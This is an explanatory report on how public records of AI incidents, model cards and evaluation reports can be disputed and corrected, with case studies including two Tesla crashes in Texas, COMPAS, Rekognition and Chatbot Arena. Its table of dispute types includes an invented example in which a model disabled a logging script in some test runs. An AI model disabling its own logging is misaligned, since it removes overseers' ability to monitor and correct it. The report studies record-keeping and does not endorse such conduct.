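# Disputing and correcting public records of AI incidents and evaluations

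## What the records are and what a dispute about one can ask for

Public records of AI incidents and evaluations make claims about what AI systems have done or can do, and about the companies and people behind them. Incident databases summarise harmful events. Model cards, which developers publish with their models, describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Third-party evaluation reports present findings from someone other than the developer. These records lack the authority of a court judgment, but they name companies and sometimes individuals, and some of what they contain is wrong or open to argument. Short of going to court, a company or person who objects has to ask the publisher for a change, because AI has few bodies that could rule on the dispute. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury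 and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjudication bodies around independent evaluation as still nascent.

### Who writes the records, and from what

An incident entry is a database's own summary of one event in which, according to its sources, an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, an editor writes the entry from source documents, mostly news articles but also some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. The entry is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters, plus fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives as the governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every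 factual claim. A company disputing an entry can complain that the editor misread an article or that the article itself was wrong, but an editor who does no reporting can readily check only the first complaint.

The amount of human judgment behind an entry varies by database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Human editors reviewed the database's 5,866 submissions, about 84% of which came from 123 named people. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, held 9,218 incidents, which language models pick out of clusters of news articles. The monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so late coverage of an event can appear as a second incident and make it seem that a firm had two failures when it had one.

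The same team consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety. Interviewees in financial services thought that good trend data could inform insurance underwriting, campaigners wanted figures that would persuade decision-makers, and one safety researcher could imagine reproducible classifications being used in legal filings. These uses mostly depend on counts and trends. One bad entry has little effect on an underwriter's figures but a much greater effect on the firm or person it describes.

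A model card comes from the developer. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such cards automatically, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019 as a structured summary of a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. For the most capable ("frontier") models, the cards have grown into long system cards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports its own pre-deployment evaluations and concludes that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties.

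Many cards are much less detailed than that. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% of them described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but fewer than 20% gave details on interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain the model's outputs. An omission is awkward to dispute because there is no statement to correct. Firms and researchers who build on a model have the most at stake, because they rely on the developer's figures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments. Such a gap doesn't prove that the card was false, because the developer and the user may have run the model under different conditions.

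A third-party evaluation report may come from a non-profit such as METR, a government institute, a commercial firm or a university group. The quality of its evidence depends on the evaluator's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, while a few had earlier or deeper access, typically under confidential contracts. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen.

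Policymakers, investors, insurers and customers want these reports, and legislators have begun to require them. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to outsiders, which protects secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to dispute a conclusion.

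### The parties

The *record keeper* is the body that publishes and maintains the record. The *subject* is the company or person the record makes a claim about. A *source* supplied the evidence, and might be a journalist, a court or an engineer with log files. The *harmed person* suffered the injury or loss, and may want the record left unchanged or their own name removed from it. The *reader* consults the record later and acts on what it shows then.

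An entry may be about a robotaxi company or a single lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. The company has a press office and can give its own account to a large audience, but the lawyer may first hear of the entry from a client who looked them up.

The record keeper and the subject can also be the same party, as when a company publishes a model card for its own model. Disputes usually come from the subject, but a dispute over a model card comes from a reader, because the company is content with its own claim.

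### What people dispute

The examples below are all invented.

| Point in dispute | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the event happened | A local paper reports that a delivery robot knocked over a cyclist; the operator replies that it had no robots in that town. |
| Whether AI was involved | A bank admits that it wrongly froze 300 accounts but blames a clerk's spreadsheet, not its fraud-detection model. |
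| Who built or ran the system | An entry names a start-up as developer of a hospital's triage tool, which the start-up had sold to another firm before the hospital's version existed. |
| Causation | A carmaker agrees that its driver-assistance software was on during a crash but blames a burst tyre. |
| Classification and severity | A school objects to the label "psychological harm" for an episode in which a chatbot insulted one pupil, who laughed it off. |
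| Test method | A developer complains that the evaluator tested its model with the production safety filter switched off. |
| Interpretation | Both sides agree that a model disabled a logging script in 4 of 200 runs; the evaluator calls it sabotage and the developer calls it clumsy debugging. |
| Confidentiality or privacy | A nurse asks a database to take their name out of an accurate entry about a dosing error. |

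Documents can often settle the disputes near the top of the table, though the record keeper may not get to see them. Fleet records show where the robots were, and a contract shows who owned the triage tool. In the disputes further down, the two sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about the record.

On causation, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They stress that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible or legally at fault. The carmaker could be right that a tyre burst, and the entry could still stand if the software then failed to slow the car. Often nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats uncertainty about cause, extent of harm, severity and technical detail as unavoidable,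 because editors work from incomplete public reports.

Classification depends on whose definition applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, whereas a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires harm that has occurred. Paeth and colleagues mention the database's entry for Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which it counts as a near-harm event. The Act's list covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A company that proves none of these happened can rebut a "serious incident" classification under the Act, but the database could still keep the event as a near harm.

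Careful people also disagree when they share a definition. Mengesha and colleagues had three raters judge whether database entries matched a precise question about autonomous vehicles and injury, and four raters judge matches to a question about AI chatbots. Agreement between the human raters averaged 0.56 on the first question and 0.68 on the second, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures are rough because there were so few raters, but they suggest that a subject who objects to a label will sometimes be honest without being clearly right.

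Disputes over test method and interpretation mostly concern evaluation reports and model cards, where the version of the model matters a great deal. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluator examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. So if a developer says that its model no longer misbehaves, the evaluator has a reason to add a note about the fix, but the finding about the old version remains true.

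A privacy dispute can concern a record that everyone agrees is accurate. The nurse, for example, wants a true statement removed. Companies make similar requests about trade secrets and security details, and they can use these legitimate reasons to hide bad ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) rejects redactions that conceal findings merely because they make the developer look bad.

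### What can happen to the record

A record keeper can respond to a dispute in six ways, listed from weakest to strongest by how far each cuts back the original claim.

1. **No change.** The reader sees the original text and no sign that anyone objected.
2. **Reply.** The subject's statement appears with the record, whose own text stays as it was. The reader gets both accounts and has to weigh them. Brundage and colleagues favour this for audits, with the auditor's answer to each objection in the record as well.
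3. **Disputed label.** The reader sees a mark showing that someone contests the claim and that the argument is still open. The mark alone gives no hint of who has the better case.
4. **Correction.** The record keeper changes the text, dates the change and leaves the rest standing. The reader sees the new wording and, if the notice is any good, what it replaced.
5. **Retraction.** A notice warns readers not to rely on the findings any longer, but the record stays readable, so they can see what it claimed.
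6. **Removal.** The reader finds a dead link or a bare notice, and can't tell whether the claim was false, private or merely inconvenient.

Anthropic issued its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a changelog of corrections two days later. One item changes the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, from "max" to "high". Another replaces "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections, and another switches the text to American spelling. Anyone who opened the card in July could see what had changed, but a reader with a saved 9 June copy would have to go back to the card to find out.

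Saved copies also limit what removal can achieve. The AI Incident Database offers its whole dataset for download, so deleting an entry from the live site doesn't remove it from the snapshots that researchers already hold.

Record keepers can combine these responses, and for many disputes a combination will fit better than any single one. For example, they could remove the nurse's name, leave the dosing error in the record and publish the hospital's reply underneath.

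### Two ways to get it wrong

Any procedure for choosing among these responses can leave a false claim in place, or weaken or remove a true one. A record keeper who requires strong proof before changing anything will keep more false claims, while one who accepts every objection from a subject will lose more true ones. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and a false claim continues to do harm in the meantime.

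A false incident entry harms its subject most, for example when a start-up loses a contract or a nurse loses a job offer. It also harms readers who avoid a sound product because of it. Removing a true claim harms the people who would have heeded the warning, the victim whose account the record no longer supports, and the source, who now looks unreliable. A wrongly accused company knows about the entry and can complain, but most people who needed a deleted warning, such as a hospital's staff buying a faulty tool, never learn that it existed. Complaints will therefore tend to push record keepers towards removing too much, even if everyone complains in good faith.

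That pressure is stronger for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that an auditor might fear being sued over honest results that lowered a company's share price.

A false claim in a model card usually makes the developer look better, so leaving it up harms customers and downstream firms rather than the developer, who has little reason to look for the mistake. A record keeper can roughly estimate these harms, but even without estimates, the balance of harms clearly differs between a nurse and a car company.

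### Comparisons from older fields

Credit reporting is a useful comparison because US law generally requires a reporting agency to investigate when a consumer disputes an item in their credit file. But a credit file is private and concerns an individual, and most of it consists of balances and payments that a lender can check against its own books. An incident entry is public, often concerns a company, and may depend on a judgment about causation that can't be checked this way.

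Vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting security flaws in software, is a closer comparison. Paeth and colleagues name the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each flaw a single identifier that everyone can cite, as an inspiration for the AI Incident Database. Engineers can often settle a dispute about a flaw by reproducing it on the affected version. A chatbot conversation that ended in harm is harder to reproduce because it happened once, with one person, and the same prompts may produce different replies the next day.

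Academic retraction is an established way to withdraw a finding while keeping it readable. An incident entry differs from a journal paper because its subject didn't write it and would often be glad to see it removed, whereas researchers write their own papers and usually stand to lose from a retraction. An evaluation report is more like a journal paper, since the evaluator has a method and data to defend, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent readers from seeing either.

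## What AI incident trackers' own rules say about disputes

A company that finds a wrong entry about itself in the AI Incident Database can find out roughly whom to write to, but not who decides, how long a decision takes or whether it can appeal. The database's editors follow detailed written rules on contested facts, and some of those rules are good, but they don't give the subject of an entry a right to a decision. The OECD's monitor, where language models do the editing, offers even less.

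### Wording

The AI Incident Database records allegations without ruling on them, so most of a subject's protection lies in how editors word its entries. In Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor match the wording of a title to the state of the evidence. For an accusation or a pending lawsuit, the editor writes "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly". If a company admits that the event happened but disputes the cause or the harm, the editor states the event as fact and qualifies only what is disputed. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor states that as fact too. After a settlement without an admission, the editor still describes the wrongdoing as "alleged".

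The settlement rule can leave both sides unhappy. If a tenant-screening firm settles a discrimination suit, the word "allegedly" stays in the record, even if the firm or the tenants want it removed. That seems fair, since companies settle both strong and weak cases.

The guide's rules for wording titles have no category for a finding that clears the subject, such as when an investigator exonerates a company, though the guide does deal with reversed reporting elsewhere.

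Editors must not infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built a system from its style or the company's market share. They should leave out a private person's name, such as that of an elderly scam victim, when it adds nothing to the account. They may name people who are central to the event, such as a lawyer who signs and files a defective AI-assisted brief. That lawyer's request for anonymity would probably fail under these rules, though data-protection law might also apply.

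The database keeps one shared list of companies, people and products, and editors merge duplicates on it. A merge rewrites every reference to the deleted name, and the ordinary interface can't undo it. If an editor wrongly merges two small firms with similar names, the remaining firm's entry will include the other's incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who suspect a bad merge to stop editing, because the repair may require recovery at database level. Naming the wrong company is about the simplest error a subject can report, but after a bad merge it could be one of the slowest to correct.

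### Where a denial goes

The AI Incident Database has two different definitions of an incident response. *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*, an older page that is still online, describes it as a public official statement from the company or person allegedly responsible for the system. The page invites anyone listed in an entry to submit one. A typical response explains what happened and why, and what the company is doing to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

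One example on that page is the response from Knightscope, a maker of security robots, after one of its machines collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. Knightscope apologised but also pointed out that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The page presents this as a proper response, and its only criticism is the lack of detail about prevention. This suggests that a company may use its response to defend itself if it also gives an explanation.

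In the 2026 guide, by contrast, a response is a concrete action that someone takes because of the incident, such as withdrawing a robot, issuing a regulatory fine or refunding customers. A statement that only says "our system did not do this" doesn't count.

Suppose a bank wants to deny an accusation that its loan model turned down qualified women. It could publish the denial and submit it as a new report, the database's term for a source document attached to an entry. The guide tells editors to add reports that contribute a formal response or a substantially different perspective. The bank could also ask an editor to mention the denial in the description, or use the "New Response" button on the entry and hope the editor applies the older definition. Submitting a report looks safest because the guide plainly allows it, but a reader who stops at the description won't see the denial.

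Editors may be more generous in practice than the new definition suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1655* concerns an allegation that Suno, which makes a music generator, trained its models on copyrighted recordings without permission. The description includes Suno's fair use defence and its acknowledgement that it trained on tens of millions of publicly accessible recordings. The page also has a mark showing that there has been a response. This is not the same as a disputed label, because a company that apologised would presumably get the same mark.

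Many companies will prefer a bare denial to the full account that the older page asks for. McGregor (2026), who founded the database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that plaintiffs can demand a company's written records of AI harms in court, so the companies that best understand a failure are also the most reluctant to document it. McGregor points to a jury's verdict against Meta and Google in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, with roughly two thousand more lawsuits pending. A lawyer who has watched that trial is unlikely to approve a frank account of what went wrong, so editors who want to hear from subjects with a sound defence need to give them an obvious place for a short denial.

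### How an entry changes

Under the guide, editors rewrite an entry's description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or AI's role. Dated notes about later developments, such as an investigation or a court ruling, are optional. Editors should correct errors openly and shouldn't quietly change which event an entry covers.

Under the rule most useful to a wrongly accused subject, editors should stop adding material to an entry, or revise it to show the uncertainty, when later reporting undermines one of its core premises. They shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI merely because an early source made it. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, editors may have to move the entry to another category or remove it from the incident collection.

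This rule depends on later reporting, so a company whose private logs show that its model was switched off has to get that evidence into a public source before the rule helps. It can publish the evidence itself, since Atherton and McGregor include company disclosures among the primary documents they prefer as sources. They also warn that institutions tend to protect themselves when describing their own responsibility, so an editor will probably give more weight to logs that an outsider has checked.

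When editors merge two duplicate records, the old number redirects to the surviving one, but the guide describes no notice for an entry that editors withdraw because AI turned out not to be involved. Without a notice, the entry is removed rather than retracted, and someone who remembers the accusation can't find out that it was wrong.

The guide also sets no deadline, doesn't specify who rules on a subject's objection, and provides no appeal. Its rules are defaults, and an editor may depart from them when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. This discretion helps a subject who finds a sympathetic editor, but it doesn't entitle the subject to anything.

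The AI Incident Database does have a formal procedure for copyright complaints. Under its *Terms of Use*, in force since 7 August 2025, a copyright owner can send a signed notice to a designated agent. The notice must identify the work and the offending material, and include a statement under penalty of perjury. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the database, promises to remove infringing material promptly, and whoever posted it can file a counter-notice to get it restored.

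The terms have no similar procedure for false statements of fact. The Collaborative reserves the right to edit or delete what users post, including incident text and editors' notes, but accepts no duty to do so and gives no assurance that the content is true. A company falsely accused in a newspaper article therefore has no procedure for getting the accusation corrected, even though the newspaper has one for getting the article taken down. Disputes about the terms themselves go to 30 days of negotiation and then arbitration, but a wrong entry isn't obviously such a dispute. The terms also cap the Collaborative's liability at $100.

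The remaining option is email. The AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page lists one address for people who want to collaborate and a link for reporting software bugs, but no contact for corrections. Without a written procedure, the subject of a record can't predict how a complaint will be handled, and outsiders can't check whether a carmaker and a solo lawyer get the same treatment. The lack of a procedure isn't evidence that editors ignore complaints, and a small team may well answer a polite message within a day.

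A deadline alone wouldn't solve this. Given the uncertainty that Paeth and colleagues describe, many objections will have no clear answer when they arrive. A useful rule would also have to specify what the editor should do if the deadline passes before the evidence comes in.

### The OECD's monitor and corrected news

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news coverage, but its published process doesn't include an editor reviewing entries before they appear. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same occurrence into an event. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (where harm is plausible but hasn't occurred) and unrelated material, then classify each article the same way. If the articles' classifications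 differ, the system uses the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system selects by their outlets' ranking.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's AI misread a scan, then discovers ten days later that the hospital had no such system. The model wrote the summary when the monitor added the entry, and the published methodology includes no step for rewriting it. If the newspaper corrects its article in place, the methodology also includes no step for checking the new version. If it publishes the correction as a separate article, that article can't be added to the original entry because the monitor's four-day window has closed.

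Even a correction published quickly could fail to change the record. It would be one of several articles counted in the vote on classification, and it would affect the summary only if it came from one of the three chosen outlets before the model wrote the text. It might be left out before either step, because the models are used to find articles about AI incidents and hazards, and an article explaining that no AI was involved is a poor match for either.

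So the system seems better at detecting accusations than at detecting that they've been discredited. This is an inference from the published steps, and OECD staff may correct entries by hand when someone complains. The methodology doesn't mention such corrections. It does warn readers that the OECD doesn't independently verify the information and that entries may contain errors, but this doesn't help the hospital.

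| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor (published methodology) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact route | Forms on each entry for new reports and responses; general email addresses | None described; an open submission process is in development |
| Reply from the subject | Yes, by invitation to anyone listed in an entry | None described |
| Label | A mark on some entries that there has been a response; no disputed label in the guide | General disclaimer; "AI generated" tag on summaries |
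| Change log | "View History" tool on entries; optional editor's notes | None described |
| Deadline for a decision | None in the guide or terms | None described |
| Who decides | Editors, with no one designated for disputes | Language models classify and summarise; no one designated for disputes |
| Appeal | None, except a counter-notice in copyright cases | None described |

Other trackers may handle disputes better or worse. They include AIAAIC (a repository of AI incidents and controversies), the AI Vulnerability Database, and Damien Charlotin's database of court cases in which someone relied on citations that AI made up.

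### Two crashes in Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men in the car died. Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) carried an early Associated Press account in which the authorities said the driver's seat had been empty. It wasn't yet clear whether the car's driver-assistance system was on. Tesla's executives soon replied that someone may have been at the wheel, and Elon Musk denied that Autopilot had played any part.

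The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took six months to establish who was sitting where in the car. It used the damaged steering wheel and the car's data recorder to determine that someone was in the driver's seat at the time of the crash and that the car had reached 67 mph (NTSB, 2021). Fortune (2023) reported, when the final report came out in February 2023, that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

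The investigators also considered adaptive cruise control, a simpler feature that holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Electrek's article *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes their reasoning. Autopilot couldn't have engaged because the road had no lane markings. Cruise control could have, but in tests it took a similar car to only about 30 mph there, and the data recorder showed stronger acceleration than cruise control could produce. The investigators concluded that cruise control had been off.

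The AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* is still titled "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People" (ACC is adaptive cruise control). The description includes the qualifier "reportedly", which the title lacks. All nine attached reports date from 2021, and in early December 2026, almost four years after the NTSB's final report, the incident's Japanese page did not mention the NTSB's findings. Several of the nine reports cover Tesla's denials. Someone who read them all would learn that the company objected, but not that federal investigators later agreed with it about Autopilot, and might mistake a correct denial for corporate spin.

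The entry's only change came when an automated classifier processed it a second time. It now lists "Lack of capability or robustness" as an additional risk category, although investigators found that the driver-assistance features were off in the crash. According to the page, no person has corrected the classification.

Under the guide's rule on reversed reporting, an editor should revise this entry or remove it from the collection. That may still happen, since version 2 is only two months old and Atherton and McGregor want editors to clean up old records in planned audits, with overconfident titles as one target. But someone first has to notice that the facts have changed. The entry shows no sign of a response from Tesla, and the guide makes nobody responsible for following an open investigation to its end, though a calendar reminder to check for the NTSB's final report would have been enough.

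Tesla was right about Autopilot, but in April 2021 an editor had conflicting accounts from the police and from a company with an obvious interest, and no way to test either. A 30-day deadline for a verdict would have produced a guess. A "disputed" label would have been accurate from the first week, and the editor could then have corrected the claim about the empty seat in October 2021 and the claim about cruise control in February 2023.

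The OECD's monitor appears to have no entry for the Spring crash, but it covers a similar one. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, in the same county, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, says that the driver had engaged the software but manually overrode it before the crash. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software wasn't to blame.

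In late November, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) still described the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot" and as direct harm from the use of an AI system. The NTSB's finding came 26 days after the crash, when the monitor's four-day window had already closed. The finding is preliminary, and the software had been running, so the event may still belong in the monitor, but the page's explanation no longer matches the best available evidence.

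The AI Incident Database handled the Katy crash much better from the start. In June, before the NTSB reported, its *Incident 1552* was titled "Tesla Driver Reportedly Said Driver-Assistance Mode Was Engaged During Fatal Texas Home Crash". The title was still accurate after the reversal, because the driver did say so. The description also included a Tesla vice president's statement that the driver had overridden the software by fully pressing the accelerator. The editor had only one news article and no investigator's findings, but still wrote an entry that was fair to both the driver and Tesla.

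The difference between the two Texas entries suggests that editors' effort is most useful on the first day, when careful wording protects subjects who never complain, including those who don't know the entry exists. Later corrections are still necessary, because a reader who opens the June version of the Katy entry will think the question is still open.

### Reports that go to governments

Companies also have to report some incidents to public authorities under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. McGregor notes that these duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such data at scale doesn't exist yet. So as of June 2026, neither law had produced anything like a public tracker, whereas US regulators publish crash reports on automated driving.

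While such a report stays with the regulator, there is no public entry to dispute, and the company can raise any disagreement with the regulator directly. If a journalist writes about the report, an incident database can build an entry from the article, and the company may be unable to rebut the entry without disclosing more of what it told the regulator.

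## Published AI findings that their subjects challenged

Tracker editors work mostly from news reports, so they can rarely test a company's denial. Evaluators and data journalists have their own evidence and can rerun an analysis when someone objects. But in six prominent disputes over AI findings, the two sides agreed on many of the facts and argued mainly about questions a correction can't settle: which measure to use, what the result meant or how serious it was.

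### COMPAS: two measures of fairness

COMPAS is software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some US courts consult the scores when deciding bail or sentences. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

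Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, had already rejected the analysis in a letter to the reporters, which the article mentioned. In July 2016 the company's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan published a full reply, arguing that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure because a judge looking at a high score needs to know how likely the person is to reoffend. That likelihood was similar for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with such scores.

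Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Scored high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| High risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Northpointe's measure: share of high scorers who reoffend | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| ProPublica's measure: share of non-reoffenders scored high risk | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

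A high score means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in Group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gave the general relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high scorers who reoffend. The false positive rate is ProPublica's measure, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool scores as low risk. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same, at least one of the two error rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. Northpointe therefore could not have met both standards by improving its calculations, and more data could not have proved that ProPublica's standard was the right one.

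ProPublica published its data and code, which let Northpointe build its reply on the same records. Northpointe kept the details of its scoring formula secret. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) used the open data to find a mistake that had not featured in the 2016 argument. The reporters had applied their two-year cut-off inconsistently and kept too many reoffenders in the dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive rates on which ProPublica relied, but it inflated Northpointe's measure, the share of high scorers who reoffended.

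ProPublica stood by its story. In December 2016 it published a separate article reporting that researchers had shown the two standards to be incompatible. To follow the whole dispute today, a reader has to find the original article, the company's paper, ProPublica's rebuttal and the later academic work.

### Rekognition: an older version of the product

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested how well commercial software could tell men's faces from women's, using photographs of members of parliament from African and Nordic countries. They reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that Amazon's Rekognition misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

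Amazon replied in a blog post by Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business. Wood objected that guessing a person's gender ("facial analysis") is a different function from matching a face to an identity ("facial recognition"), so the audit's results were not evidence of how accurately police could identify suspects. He added that Amazon had released a new version in November 2018 and that it advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%.

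The objection about the version was accurate, but it didn't make the finding false, because the paper was about the product that customers could buy in August 2018. The objection about functions was fair against anyone who cited the audit as a test of police face matching, but Raji and Buolamwini had described their task as gender classification. The 99% threshold was even less relevant because it applied to matching.

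Amazon ran the new version on similar photographs of parliamentarians and reported no false matches, but this was again a test of matching. It also ran a test that did address the audit, on gender classification, using more than 12,000 images, and reported no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups. However, Amazon described that test in a blog post rather than in a study that outsiders could repeat. In April 2019, a group of AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio published an open letter defending the audit.

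The paper's results remained unchanged. It still describes how the 2018 version of Rekognition performed, and readers have to look elsewhere for Amazon's claims about the version that replaced it. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, without conceding that the audit was right.

### Legal research tools: the wrong product

The Stanford study of legal research tools is the clearest case in which an objection led to new evidence, though that evidence was unfavorable to the company that objected. In May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues released *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The first version covered Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson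 Reuters. Each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions or slightly more.

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of practical guidance, and the company sold a different tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for questions about statutes and cases. The researchers answered that they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool more than once and been refused. After the objection, the company gave them access.

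| Thomson Reuters tool | Hallucination rate before the objection | After the study's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 17% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Not tested | About 33% |

The right product did about twice as badly on this measure as the wrong one, Ask Practical Law AI. It did answer more questions accurately, because Ask Practical Law AI often gave an incomplete answer or none. Thomson Reuters then raised a different objection, saying that its internal tests showed accuracy of about 90% and suggesting that the researchers had asked questions its customers rarely ask. The Stanford set did include some deliberately awkward questions, such as ones with a false premise. How many such questions a fair test should include is a matter of judgment, much like the question about COMPAS.

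Readers today mostly see the extended version, which appeared in a journal in 2025 and gives a range of 17% to 33%. The first version's figure for Ask Practical Law AI was correct, but it misled readers who naturally assumed it described Thomson Reuters' main research tool. The company could have prevented that confusion by giving the researchers access when they first asked.

### Chatbot Arena: a reply to each claim

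Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues (2025) claimed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard favoured large companies, because Arena let some of them test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The Decoder reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, ahead of its Llama 4 release, while Google had tested 10 and Amazon 7.

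Arena answered with a list of claims that it considered wrong.

| Claim, in Arena's summary | Arena's answer | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models are 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure is 40.9% | Whether to count "open-weight" models such as Llama, which anyone can download |
| Private testing can add more than 100 points | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as votes come in | Assumptions in a simulation |
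| Identical copies of a model can get substantially different scores | The scores, 1069 and 1054, have overlapping margins of error | How to read random variation |
| Large labs get preferential treatment | Any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and Arena tested nine for Cohere in 2025 | Whether equal rules are enough when use is unequal |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Arena published it on 1 March 2024 | What the published policy covered |
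| Training on Arena data can bring a 112% gain | The experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge | Which benchmark the result applies to |

The last row is the simplest to correct. If a sentence in the paper gave the impression that the gain was on the live leaderboard, the researchers could fix it by naming the benchmark. The 8.8% figure also needs little more than a clear definition of "open source", which can mean that a developer released its training data and code, or only the finished model.

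Arena's answer about the policy is less convincing. A policy had been public for over a year, so "unstated" was too strong. But Arena promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests the existing text had not made this clear.

The dispute over the 100-point gain depends on how much scores vary between versions. The researchers simulated private testing by drawing scores at random from a bell curve and keeping the highest. The highest of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen this standard deviation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests, would imply a standard deviation of only about 5 points in the same simple model.

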